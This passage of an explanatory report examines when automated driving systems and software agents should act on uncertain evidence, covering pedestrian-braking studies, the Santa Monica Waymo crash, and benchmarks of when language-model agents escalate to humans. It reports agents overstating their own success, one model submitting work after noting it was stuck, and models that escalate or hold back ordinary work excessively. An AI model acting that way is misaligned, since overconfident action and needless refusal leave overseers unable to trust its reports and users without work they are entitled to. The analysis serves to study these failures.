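The last row is the optimal control case, in which a car acts late because the cost function its designers chose makes late action optimal. The filter row assumes that the software treats even an unlikely hazard as an obstacle. Real cars often combine several of these features, so a tester would also need access to the software to be sure of the cause.

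### Learned driving systems

Many recent driving systems have no separate forecast or planner to inspect. These *end-to-end* systems use a neural network, trained on examples of driving, to convert sensor data directly into a planned path. If such a system brakes late, the cause is usually in its training.

End-to-end driving models respond poorly to pedestrian hazards in simulation. *Controllable and Photorealistic Pedestrian Risky Motion Generation for End-to-End Driving Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports tests of seven models in reconstructed street scenes, with and without an added pedestrian who behaves dangerously. The pedestrian's presence lowered the average driving score from 88.8 to 47.4, mainly because collisions ended the runs early. The models still kept to the road. The paper lists comfort scores for three of them, and all stayed at 99 or above after the pedestrian was added.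 Hard braking at the last moment would likely have lowered those scores, so the models probably braked too little or not at all.

*Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) found late or missing braking in two models, LEAD and SimLingo, that had scored well on a standard benchmark. LEAD uses cameras, radar and lidar, while SimLingo uses only cameras. On ten routes with jaywalkers, LEAD collided on seven and SimLingo on five. On fifteen routes with hidden road users, LEAD collided on nine and SimLingo on six.

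In one run, a child ran across the road on a stormy night. The child came into SimLingo's view 0.65 seconds before the car hit them at 36 km/h. At that speed, a car travels about 6.5 m in 0.65 seconds and needs at least 7.1 m to stop when braking at 7 m/s², so braking alone would not have been enough, and SimLingo would have had to approach more slowly. LEAD had 1.2 seconds, but it alternated between braking and accelerating and hit the child at 21 km/h. It probably had room to stop, unless it was going much faster when the child appeared. Both responses would count as late, but the two cars failed in different ways.

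A model can't learn to slow for hidden pedestrians from recordings that contain no such cases, so *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* creates them by inserting parked vehicles and pedestrians into reconstructed street scenes. It scores slowing before the pedestrian appears separately from braking afterwards, and 1 is the best possible score.

| Model | Slowing beforehand | Braking afterwards | Free of predicted collisions |
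|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, before training | 0.10 | 0.09 | 26% |
| AutoVLA, after five rounds | 0.58 | 0.12 | 58% |
| ReCogDrive, before training | 0.30 | 0.05 | 39% |
| ReCogDrive, after five rounds | 0.63 | 0.19 | 77% |

Before the extra training, the models neither slowed early nor braked late. Afterwards they slowed early, much as the scripted expert did in its demonstrations, and this accounted for most of the gain in safety. Their late braking barely improved. The models responded weakly even when the pedestrian was in plain view, so they were not waiting for strong evidence before acting in full.

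Training can also make a model too cautious. A third model, LAW, avoided predicted collisions 97% of the time before the extra training, but only by hardly moving, and it braked needlessly in every scene without a pedestrian. When the team trained ReCogDrive without the matching pedestrian-free scenes, its collision-free rate rose from 75% to 94%, but its progress on clear roads fell from 0.67 to 0.22, a loss that collision rates alone would not show.

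The team also had ReCogDrive control the speed of a full-size car on a test track with a pedestrian dummy. The original model passed the dummy safely in one of five runs, and the retrained model in four of five. When the dummy appeared, the retrained model was driving at 2.9 m/s and had 3.6 seconds to respond, compared with 4.0 m/s and 1.9 seconds for the original. Five runs each is very little evidence. If the two models were equally good, the retrained one would still get at least four of the five successes about 10% of the time by chance.

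Further training, in which the simulated car's own driving affected what happened next, doubled ReCogDrive's rate of safe passage in simulation from 43% to 86%. On the track, that version was travelling at 4.4 m/s when the dummy appeared and passed safely in only two of five runs. The researchers suspect that this training put too much weight on the first point of each planned path relative to the rest.

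## Does early caution prevent harm on the road?

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off. She had minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the taxi braked hard and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

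That comparison concerns what the taxi did once the girl was visible, but US regulators were also interested in what it did before. Five days after the crash, NHTSA (2026) began investigating whether the taxi had "exercised appropriate caution", given the nearby school, the time of day and the presence of children.

According to NHTSA's opening document, the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. NTSB's later *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which draws on video from the school and the taxi, gives a slightly different account. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign, and the girl got out of the fifth and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban in front. The empty taxi had just dropped off a passenger outside the school and was passing the queue in the opposite direction, and any vehicle in that queue might have been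 letting out a child.

The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet (12 m) earlier. The NTSB does not give the taxi's speed inside that zone.

Neither NHTSA nor NTSB seems to have announced a conclusion to its investigation by early December, and NTSB's account is preliminary. A Reuters report of 9 November, published in Claims Journal as *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), mentions NHTSA's inquiry without giving an outcome.

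### How Waymo models a human driver

Waymo did not name the model behind the 14 mph figure, but it was probably NIEON, which stands for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, describe the model in a paper that Waymo first released in 2022. It works in three steps:

1. The modelled driver starts with an ordinary expectation about what another road user will do. An analyst marks when evidence against that expectation first appears and when it becomes clear.
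2. A formula fitted to recorded human crashes and near-crashes turns the time between those two moments into a response time. The longer the evidence takes to become clear, the later the driver responds.
3. The driver brakes, with deceleration building at 30 m/s³ to a maximum of 8.3 m/s². The simulation also tries braking while swerving left and right, and rejects any swerve that would leave the road or hit a fixed object.

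The modelled driver copies the speed and path of the Waymo car until the conflict begins. The NIEON comparison therefore does not account for a human who would have approached more slowly. If the Waymo car drives too fast past a line of vehicles at a school, the modelled driver does too. A Waymo car that slows early also gains no advantage over the model. Scanlon and colleagues say this explicitly, and they chose the design to isolate the reaction from everything before it.

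The choice matters because NIEON is also the standard that the Waymo system must meet in the tests that *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes. Engineers already expect a faster response to pedestrians and other vulnerable road users than to vehicles. They can make the standard stricter by shortening the modelled response time, but the test would still measure only the reaction.

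In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues that this is the wrong comparison for Santa Monica. He says that a child appearing between vehicles at drop-off time is an ordinary event, which a careful driver would have allowed for in advance. He makes a similar argument about a Zoox robotaxi that hit an opening car door on 17 January. Zoox called the contact unavoidable, but a careful driver might have slowed or moved left on seeing somebody in a newly parked car. Alsterda and Gerdes's test car made a similar adjustment when it moved 11 cm away from a door before it opened.

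Waymo has since introduced a model called ReD (Reference Driver) that could represent a more careful approach. Waymo (2026) says ReD can show how a competent driver anticipates risks and avoids entering a conflict. But the published tests don't yet demonstrate this for hidden pedestrians. In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) tested the underlying model on three conflicts, all between vehicles: a vehicle ahead that brakes, an oncoming one that crosses the centre line, and one that fails to give way at a junction.

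In those tests, the modelled driver continues with its current plan until accumulated surprise reaches a threshold, and only then makes a completely new one. In one run, a vehicle ahead braked suddenly. The driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive it, another 0.6 to reach the threshold, and 0.2 to move from one pedal to the other. The driver also assumes that other people will follow the rules of the road until there is evidence that they won't. Schumann and colleagues explain that without this assumption it would be too cautious, since almost any vehicle in the next lane could physically swerve across.

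Builders of such a model would have to decide how strongly its driver should expect children on a school street to follow the rules. An earlier model in the same family, by Engström and colleagues, slowed beside a double-parked vehicle only if its beliefs included the possibility of a hidden pedestrian. The same software could therefore rate the Santa Monica approach as reasonable or careless, depending on the probability it starts with.

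The number of plans a model considers also affects how often it crashes. In the hardest version of the oncoming-vehicle test, Schumann and colleagues' model crashed in 82.3% of runs, compared with 51.6% when it could consider ten times as many plans. Most of the human volunteers also crashed in that version, so the model was more realistic when it considered fewer plans, but matching human drivers may not be a good enough standard.

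### The approach and the reaction in Santa Monica

Steady braking over a given distance reduces the square of a car's speed by a fixed amount. According to Waymo, the taxi slowed from 17 to 6 mph, which reduced the square of its speed by 17² − 6², or 253. The same braking over the same distance would have stopped a car travelling at √253, or 15.9 mph. By these figures, the taxi was only about 1 mph too fast to stop short of the girl.

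The table compares that with the benefit of the taxi's faster reaction. Suppose that the taxi's brakes began to act half a second after the girl came into view, and that both the taxi and the modelled human braked as hard as NIEON does. For the human to hit her at 14 mph, the human's brakes must have come on about a quarter of a second after the taxi's. The table applies both reaction times to lower approach speeds, with the girl appearing at the same distance each time.

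| Approach speed | Impact speed with the taxi's reaction | Impact speed with the human's reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 16 mph | Stops in time | 11 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 8 mph |
| 14 mph | Stops in time | 2 mph |
| 13 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

Making both reactions a quarter of a second faster or slower changes the human's figures by up to about 4 mph, but the human still stops in time from 13 mph. So Waymo is probably right that its car reacted better than an attentive person would have at the same speed. Koopman is right that this doesn't show the car drove better, because a person with slower reactions who passed the queue at 13 mph would not have hit her.

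The calculation treats the girl as standing still, which understates the benefit of a slower approach. She came from the taxi's left, and it hit her near its right headlight, so she had almost crossed its path. A slower taxi would have taken longer to reach her, so she might have got out of its way even if it had not stopped.

The taxi would have stopped in time if it had been going 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left. The queue of vehicles extended past the end of that zone, so the hazard did too. A car that slows only where its map shows a lower limit can speed up while children are still getting out of vehicles beside it.

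This doesn't establish how fast the taxi should have been going. We know where the girl appeared only in hindsight, and she might have stepped out closer to the taxi. Even reacting as it did, the taxi would have hit her at 13 mph if she had appeared 4 m ahead. The calculation also depends on Waymo's speeds, which the company gives only approximately. The Robot Report notes that the 14 mph figure is hard to verify because Waymo had not released video of the crash.

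### Evidence from more than one crash

Waymo's simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017 provide broader evidence. Investigators reconstructed the crashes, and Waymo replaced one of the vehicles in each with its own simulated car. Waymo (2022) reports that its car prevented more than half of the potentially avoidable crashes without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing to let another vehicle turn across its path.

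That left 16 conflicts in which the car had to brake hard or swerve:

| Result in the 16 conflicts | Waymo car | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

The Waymo car's better reactions prevented two more crashes than NIEON's did. The way it drove before a conflict arose prevented more than half of all the crashes in the set, but the comparison with NIEON excludes that earlier driving. If the simulations are accurate, most of the benefit came from avoiding dangerous situations.

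But the approach here also includes driving within the speed limit and obeying traffic lights. Police had reported that many of the original drivers were impaired. The simulated car may therefore have avoided some of the crashes simply by driving legally, and the results don't show how many it avoided by slowing for a hazard it was unsure about.

The method is also biased, because replaying crashes that human drivers had can show that caution would have prevented some of them but can't show new crashes that caution might cause. Scanlon and colleagues also excluded the crashes that extra slowing is most likely to cause, those in which another vehicle hit the simulated car from behind, because braking or swerving by the car in front does not prevent them.

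Simulations of hidden pedestrians isolate the effect of caution better. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a planner that tracked its belief about a pedestrian collided far less often than a purely reactive one. The size of that difference doesn't apply to ordinary streets, where nearly all parked vehicles hide nobody, but the tests do show how badly a car can perform if it waits for a pedestrian to appear before adjusting its speed.

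Engström and colleagues describe a classic experiment by Senders and colleagues in which volunteers drove wearing a helmet with a visor that repeatedly blocked their view. When the researchers made the blocked periods longer, the volunteers drove more slowly. When the researchers fixed the speed and let the volunteers control the visor, they opened it sooner at higher speeds. In a more recent experiment by Pekkanen and colleagues, people also opened the visor sooner when they were closer to the vehicle ahead.

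These experiments support the idea that people slow down to limit their uncertainty. But a driver who can't see the road at all is in a different position from one with a clear lane beside a queue of vehicles, so we can't infer from the experiments whether an ordinary driver would have passed that queue at 17 mph or 13 mph. Graubohm and colleagues observed that even prudent drivers don't usually pass parked cars slowly enough to stop for anybody who might emerge, so a typical human approach may not be safe.

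Koopman told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes but older drivers have much better safety records. This fits the view that judgement matters more than reaction speed, but it is only suggestive, because the two groups also differ in experience and probably in when, where and how recklessly they drive.

Slowing early is not enough if the vehicle then drives on while the hazard remains. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a recall of Waymo vehicles that could pass a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. According to Claims Journal, the defect could make a vehicle drive on after slowing or stopping. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations. In one, a driverless car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

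Waymo said it had installed a software fix across its fleet by mid-November 2025, but most of the incidents under review happened later. In these cases, the car was right to act cautiously at first but stopped doing so too soon. Counting how often cars slow near school buses would not have revealed this problem.

### What caution costs other road users

The most direct danger of slowing is a collision from behind. If the Santa Monica taxi had slowed from 17 to 13 mph with another car following, and that driver had taken 1.5 seconds to respond and then slowed in the same way, the gap between them would have shrunk by about 2.7 m. With an emergency stop from 17 mph, it would have shrunk by 11.4 m by the time both vehicles had stopped. Slowing early is therefore the gentler option if a child runs out, but nearly always nobody does, and then slowing adds a small risk.

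Waymo can estimate that risk by simulating how a following driver responds when a Waymo car slows, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). The simulated driver reacts to the car's motion by braking or swerving after a delay. To judge a policy of slowing near schools, the company could run this model over all the uneventful passes and add up the risk. Counting rear-end collisions alone would not be enough, since a car can also be hit from behind while waiting at a red light.

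Covering 100 m at 13 mph instead of 17 mph adds only about 4 seconds to each pass. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often somebody runs out. If it happens once in 100,000 passes at drop-off time, the total delay is about 112 hours for each occasion when the lower speed helps. Most people would probably accept that to avoid hitting a child. If it happens once in 100 million passes, the delay is about 112,000 hours, and a planner might do better to slow only when children or queuing vehicles are in sight. Drivers stuck behind the car lose time too.

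On busy roads, acting early can also reduce the number of vehicles that get through. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) studied this at Delft University of Technology in *How Far Ahead Should Autonomous Vehicles Start Resolving Predicted Conflicts?*. Their software predicts how likely another vehicle is to be at each point on the road at any moment in the next few seconds. The further ahead it predicts, the larger the area where that vehicle might be, so a car that starts keeping clear of the area earlier needs more road. The researchers calculated how this extra space affects traffic flow.

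In a case study using a standard model of how drivers follow one another, efficiency fell rapidly once cars began resolving predicted conflicts more than 1.5 seconds ahead. Cars could act earlier on motorways, but at urban junctions they had to respond only to conflicts a short time ahead. Uncertainty grew especially fast at high speeds, where drivers had to choose a direction, and where traffic was changing state.

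At 17 mph, a car covers 11.4 m in 1.5 seconds. It needs about 8 m to stop when braking at 7 m/s² after a half-second delay, so a limit of 1.5 seconds leaves some room on a school street. At 15 m/s (34 mph), the car covers 22.5 m in that time but needs 23.6 m to stop, so even full braking would start slightly too late.

The 1.5 seconds should not be read as a general limit on caution, though. Li and colleagues studied vehicles whose movements the car was already predicting, but it can't predict the movements of a hidden child. Slowing beside a queue shortens the car's stopping distance in case a conflict arises. Their calculation also assumes that the car reserves space for everywhere the other vehicle might go. A contingency planner, which needs only a first move that suits each possibility, might reduce traffic flow less for the same warning time.

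A cautious car can also block a street if it stops to ask a human for confirmation. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stalled in the streets, and their requests for confirmation reportedly piled up. A single car that stops to check causes little trouble, but in a power cut many cars are likely to meet the same problem at once.

Suppose a support team can answer 60 requests a minute. At 50 requests a minute, most cars get an answer quickly. At 90 a minute, the backlog grows by 30 every minute, and after ten minutes a new request has to wait five minutes. Each waiting car may hold up the vehicles behind it, including other robotaxis. An operator therefore has to plan for peak demand and give its cars something safe to do if no answer comes.

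### The missing data

The disagreement over Santa Monica is mostly about approach speeds, which are much easier to measure than crash rates. If the speeds of vehicles passing a school at drop-off time have a standard deviation of 4 mph, about 250 passes by robotaxis and 250 by human drivers would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 1 mph at the usual 5% significance level. It would take nearly 5 million passes by each group to have the same chance, at the same significance level, of detecting a drop in the collision rate from 1 in 100,000 passes to 1 in 200,000.

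A car should go slower when it can see less, so comparing average speeds is not enough. Researchers would need to match passes by the length of the queue, the width of the road and the presence of children. They could then calculate the share of passes in which each vehicle could have stopped for somebody stepping out at a given distance. To measure the drawbacks of caution, they would also need records of how often cars slowed unnecessarily, how hard they braked, and how often somebody hit them from behind soon afterwards.

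NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had driven through a school zone, how the company sets speeds there, and how its cars detect children and groups of children. For reportable incidents, it requested video starting 30 seconds before contact, along with the car's speed, its planned paths and its predictions of what others would do. The 30 seconds before contact are important because they would include the car's approach. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes these questions but not the answers.

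NHTSA did not ask for the speeds of other drivers on the same streets, so even a complete reply would not allow a comparison with human drivers. Waymo's cars probably record many of those speeds with their sensors, so the company may already be able to make the comparison.

Companies publish some safety data. Scanlon and colleagues cite an earlier Waymo release covering 6.1 million miles of automated driving in 2019, with 18 actual collisions or contacts and 29 simulated ones. But IIHS points out that the United States has no national requirement to report vehicle miles travelled, so outsiders can't always work out even a basic crash rate. Even with total mileage, they wouldn't know how many of those miles were driven past schools at drop-off time.

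Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser to NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release the Santa Monica video, including what the girl was doing before she emerged. The footage would help show whether there was an earlier sign of danger, but only in that one crash. A city could learn more about ordinary driving by placing a camera and a speed sensor outside a few schools to record robotaxis and human drivers passing the same queues. It would not need a company's permission to do this.

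## How sure should a software agent be before it acts without asking?

A driving system has seconds to respond and usually nobody to consult. A software agent, by contrast, can often choose between going ahead and asking a human before each action, such as editing a file, running a command or sending an email.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose the agent has picked an action that is right with probability p. Asking a human costs c, whatever the answer turns out to be, and a wrong action costs w. A right action costs nothing, and for now the human always knows the right answer. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p)·w, so the agent should ask when c is less than (1 − p)·w, which is the same as

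p < 1 − c/w

If an error does four times as much harm as asking, the threshold for acting without asking is a 1 − 1/4, or 75%, chance of being right. At 70%, acting does 1.2 times as much harm as asking on average, and at 80% it does 0.8 times as much.

| Cost of an error, in questions | Ask if the chance of being right is below |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 75% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 50 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% |

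The last row gives almost the same rule as the one for a car that should brake whenever the chance of a hazard exceeds about 0.1%. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) credits Chow (1970) with showing that a cost threshold of this kind is an optimal rule for declining to answer.

Humans also make mistakes. If the human is right with probability h, the expected loss from asking is c + (1 − h)·w, and the threshold falls to h − c/w. If a reviewer is right 90% of the time and an error is four times as bad as a question, the agent should ask only when it is less than 65% confident.

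The agent also has to estimate p. If its estimates are 20 points too high and it applies a 75% threshold, it acts whenever the true probability is above 55%. Just above that point, the expected loss from acting is 1.8 times the loss from asking a question. If its estimates are 20 points too low, it asks whenever the true probability is below 95%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that the expected loss rises with the size of such a bias in either direction.

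### Eight models without a stated cost

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then measured which thresholds language models apply when nobody tells them how to weigh making an error against asking a question. Using records of real human decisions, they had the models predict whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher.

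Each trial had two turns. In the first, the model received a case and usually a hint about how predictable such cases are, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. It gave a one-sentence reason and a prediction. In the second turn, it received its prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate. The researchers sampled 250 cases per condition, or 50 when the model reasoned at length first.

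They then fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rate at different levels of accuracy. A model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which its line crosses 50%. The right-hand column below shows the equivalent cost ratio, calculated using the rule above.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Behaves as if an error cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 questions |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 questions |
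| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 questions |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 questions |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 questions |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 questions |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | No finite number |

For the last two models, the fitted line stays above 50% even at perfect accuracy. The right threshold depends on costs that the prompt left out, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with the larger GPT-5-mini would get an agent that acts on much weaker evidence. A single threshold for each model is also only a rough summary, because some models' escalation rates rose and fell as accuracy increased.

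To infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy, the researchers removed the hint and found the accuracy that would have produced the same escalation rate with the hint present. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 model-condition pairs (66%). Their average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their true average accuracies ranged from 75% to 80%. GPT-5-mini's estimates were up to 38 points too low in some conditions and up to 27 points too high in others, but these errors largely cancelled out, so its average estimate of 80% was close to its true average of 78%. The method assumes that a model applies the same escalation threshold with and without the hint. If removing the hint itself makes a model escalate less often, the method counts that as overconfidence.

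The paper's abstract lists autonomous driving among its domains. The driving task comes from the Moral Machine, a survey about whom a car should save in an unavoidable crash, so it is irrelevant to when a car should brake. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju excluded it from their main results. The six models they tested on it escalated in 68% to 100% of cases.

### Stating the cost and allowing time to reason

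The researchers next told two models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, and let them reason longer before deciding. A decision counted as correct if the model escalated when accuracy was below 75% and acted when it was above.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

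Qwen needed both changes. Extra reasoning alone made its predictions more accurate, but it also escalated less, and the two effects cancelled out.

Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked best. The team trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers showing how to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. The model then chose correctly in nearly every case, including all the film cases, which it had not trained on.

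This result is much less impressive than it sounds, because the hint gave the model the accuracy figure and left only the arithmetic. Without the hint, the model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and the share of correct decisions fell to about 84%. Such a guess does little harm when an error is as bad as 2 or 50 questions, because the thresholds, 50% and 98%, are far from the guess. When an error is as bad as 4 questions, the threshold is 75%, close to the model's guesses, and the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

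Not all eight models were leading models when the paper appeared in March 2026, and far stronger ones have come out since. The thresholds for those eight are of little use today. Getting a reliable estimate of p is the harder problem, and it remains in newer models.

### How well agents predict their own success

An agent is *calibrated* if it succeeds in 80% of the cases where it gives an 80% chance of success, and likewise at every other level. But as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out, an agent could be calibrated by always giving its average success rate, and its estimates would then never show which tasks need a human. A useful estimate also has to be higher for tasks that succeed than for tasks that fail.

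Coding agents have done badly on both counts. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks, then had the same models judge the finished work.

| Model | Average estimate of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

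If one error is as bad as asking four questions, submitting all of Gemini's work unreviewed would be as bad as asking about 3.1 questions per task, yet its average estimate was above the 75% threshold for submitting without asking. Telling the models to look for bugs before judging reduced the overconfidence. But GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad work, so rescaling its original estimates corrected them better. Claude's and Gemini's estimates fell further for bad work, although 100 tasks were too few to be sure of the difference.

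In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that models' decisions to accept work were roughly consistent with their own estimates of success, but the estimates were too high. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure, and chose contracts that the model had a 50% chance of being able to complete. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half the contracts and made a profit, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even.

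That finding is compatible with the wide range of thresholds in *Act or Escalate?*, because Barkan and colleagues fitted a separate attitude to risk for each model. It also suggests that better estimates would improve decisions even if models kept weighing costs as they do now.

Some newer models give more informative estimates than others. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compares the stated confidence of several companies' models with their accuracy on research questions. The table applies a 90% threshold to the paper's results for two of these models, assuming that one error is as bad as asking ten questions.

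| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at 90% confidence or above | 123 of 123 | 97 of 123 |
| Errors among those answers | 21 | 5 |
| Questions to a human | 0 | 26 |
| Total cost, in questions | 210 | 76 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence averaged 98.5%, and it would not have asked about anything at any threshold up to 90%. Fable 5 would have made 13 errors if it had never asked. Asking every time would have caught them all but required 130 questions, whereas the 26 questions it did ask caught eight. When the relevant evidence was buried, 89% of the answers Fable 5 gave with at least 90% confidence were right, down from 95%.

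Both models have successors, but overconfidence persists. In a pilot test in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), GPT-6 Luna had to match legal texts to court holdings, and some questions had no correct option. It picked one anyway in 60% of those cases, with an average confidence of 91%. Discarding answers below 90% confidence removed many of the wrong picks, but finding the right cut-off requires cases with known answers. A 75% threshold from the cost formula can't simply be applied to a model's stated confidence.

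### Does stating a threshold help?

A developer might instead write the threshold into the agent's instructions. Moon tested this with small open models that could answer a factual question or abstain. At a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should have increased it. An agent that often asks before acting may therefore be reacting to the wording of its instructions rather than to how serious an error would be.

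According to Moon, an earlier test in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) found that four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, they still scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues trace part of the problem to how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Because an error and an abstention forfeit the same point, the threshold is 1 − 1 = 0, and the best policy is always to guess.

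Training can reward accurate estimates directly. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a small agent state its confidence q at every step of a task and rewarded it with

1 − (q − Y)²

where Y is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the true chance of success is p, the average reward changes with q at the rate 2(p − q), so it is highest when q equals p. In a simulated household, this training cut the average gap between confidence and success from 42 points to below 12 without reducing the success rate. The agent mainly got better at recognising which tasks it would fail. Telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task remained hard, though an agent needs that ability if it is to notice that its current attempt is going wrong.

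A developer can also take the estimate from the agent's record on similar tasks. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports that an estimator based on past experience had the lowest calibration error of any method it tested on all nine datasets. But the past tasks have to resemble the new ones. When Moon calibrated a threshold on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the result at 75% was worse than always abstaining.

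### HiL-Bench: too many questions or too few

The trials in *Act or Escalate?* ended with an explicit choice between acting and escalating. In ordinary work, an agent must first notice that something is missing. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) test this in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 300 programming and database tasks from which they removed or obscured essential information. The tasks contain 1,131 such gaps, called blockers. A request might mention "quick pit stops", for instance, without defining "quick". Most blockers become apparent only after the agent starts work, and it can't resolve them without asking.

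The agent's questions go to another language model that plays the human. It gives the missing information if the question targets a blocker and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant. The benchmark's main measure combines precision, the share of questions that are relevant, with recall, the share of blockers that the agent resolves:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

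An agent that never asks resolves none of the blockers, while one that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, and scores 14.5%.

At launch in April 2026, four models completed 86% to 91% of the database tasks when they had all the information from the start, but did much worse when they had to ask for it.

| Model, database tasks | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 | Tasks completed |
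|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14% | 55% | 22% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 54% | 32% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 36% | 45% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 54% | 58% | 39% |

On the programming tasks, the completion rate fell from 67–85% to under 10%. The GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing. Claude often did, but a better estimate of p would not have prevented 45% of its failures in one class, because in those it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted the work anyway.

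Models have improved quickly since then. On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard in early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 79.7 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77.3, compared with 38.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 9.7 for GPT-5.4. The scores are unlabelled but probably completion rates, since GPT-5.4's score is close to its combined rate at launch. If so, the newer agents miss far fewer blockers, but the scores don't measure how many needless questions they ask.

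Ask-F1 does count needless questions, but it gives them a fixed weight relative to unresolved blockers. Suppose a task has four blockers. One agent asks two questions and resolves two blockers, while another asks eight and resolves all four. Both score 67%, but only the second can complete the task, so it is the better agent if a failed task is worse than six extra questions.

Every task in HiL-Bench also requires the agent to ask questions, much as a pedestrian entered the road in every simulation by Chen and colleagues. The benchmark therefore can't measure how often an agent would interrupt someone with questions when the task was clear from the start.

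Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model to ask better questions. It gained 0.3 points for a relevant question and lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one, so asking raised its expected score whenever the chance of relevance was above 25%, even without counting a further reward for the share of blockers it found. Both precision and recall improved. Training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks, so the model had evidently learned something more general than a list of typical gaps in databases.

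### What a single threshold leaves out

The threshold is right for one yes-or-no decision with known losses, because the expected loss from acting falls steadily as p rises while the loss from asking stays the same, so the two are equal at only one value of p. It can still be right for a long series of actions if their losses add up. But one question often settles many actions. Suppose an agent is 80% sure that a project has ended and has 30 of its folders to delete, and each wrong deletion is as bad as asking four questions. Taken one at a time, each deletion has an expected loss equal to 0.8 questions, so the agent should go ahead. Deleting all 30 has an expected loss equal to 24 questions, when a single question would settle whether to delete them. For the whole batch, the threshold is 1 − 1/120, or about 99%.

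An agent can also reconsider as it works. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, treats escalation as a stopping problem, as Wald did with inspection. The agent hands over once the expected loss from continuing exceeds the expected loss from deferring. Shaikh proves a bound on the excess loss that depends on how well calibrated the agent's running estimate is, and concludes that calibration matters more than a cleverer way of choosing whom to ask.

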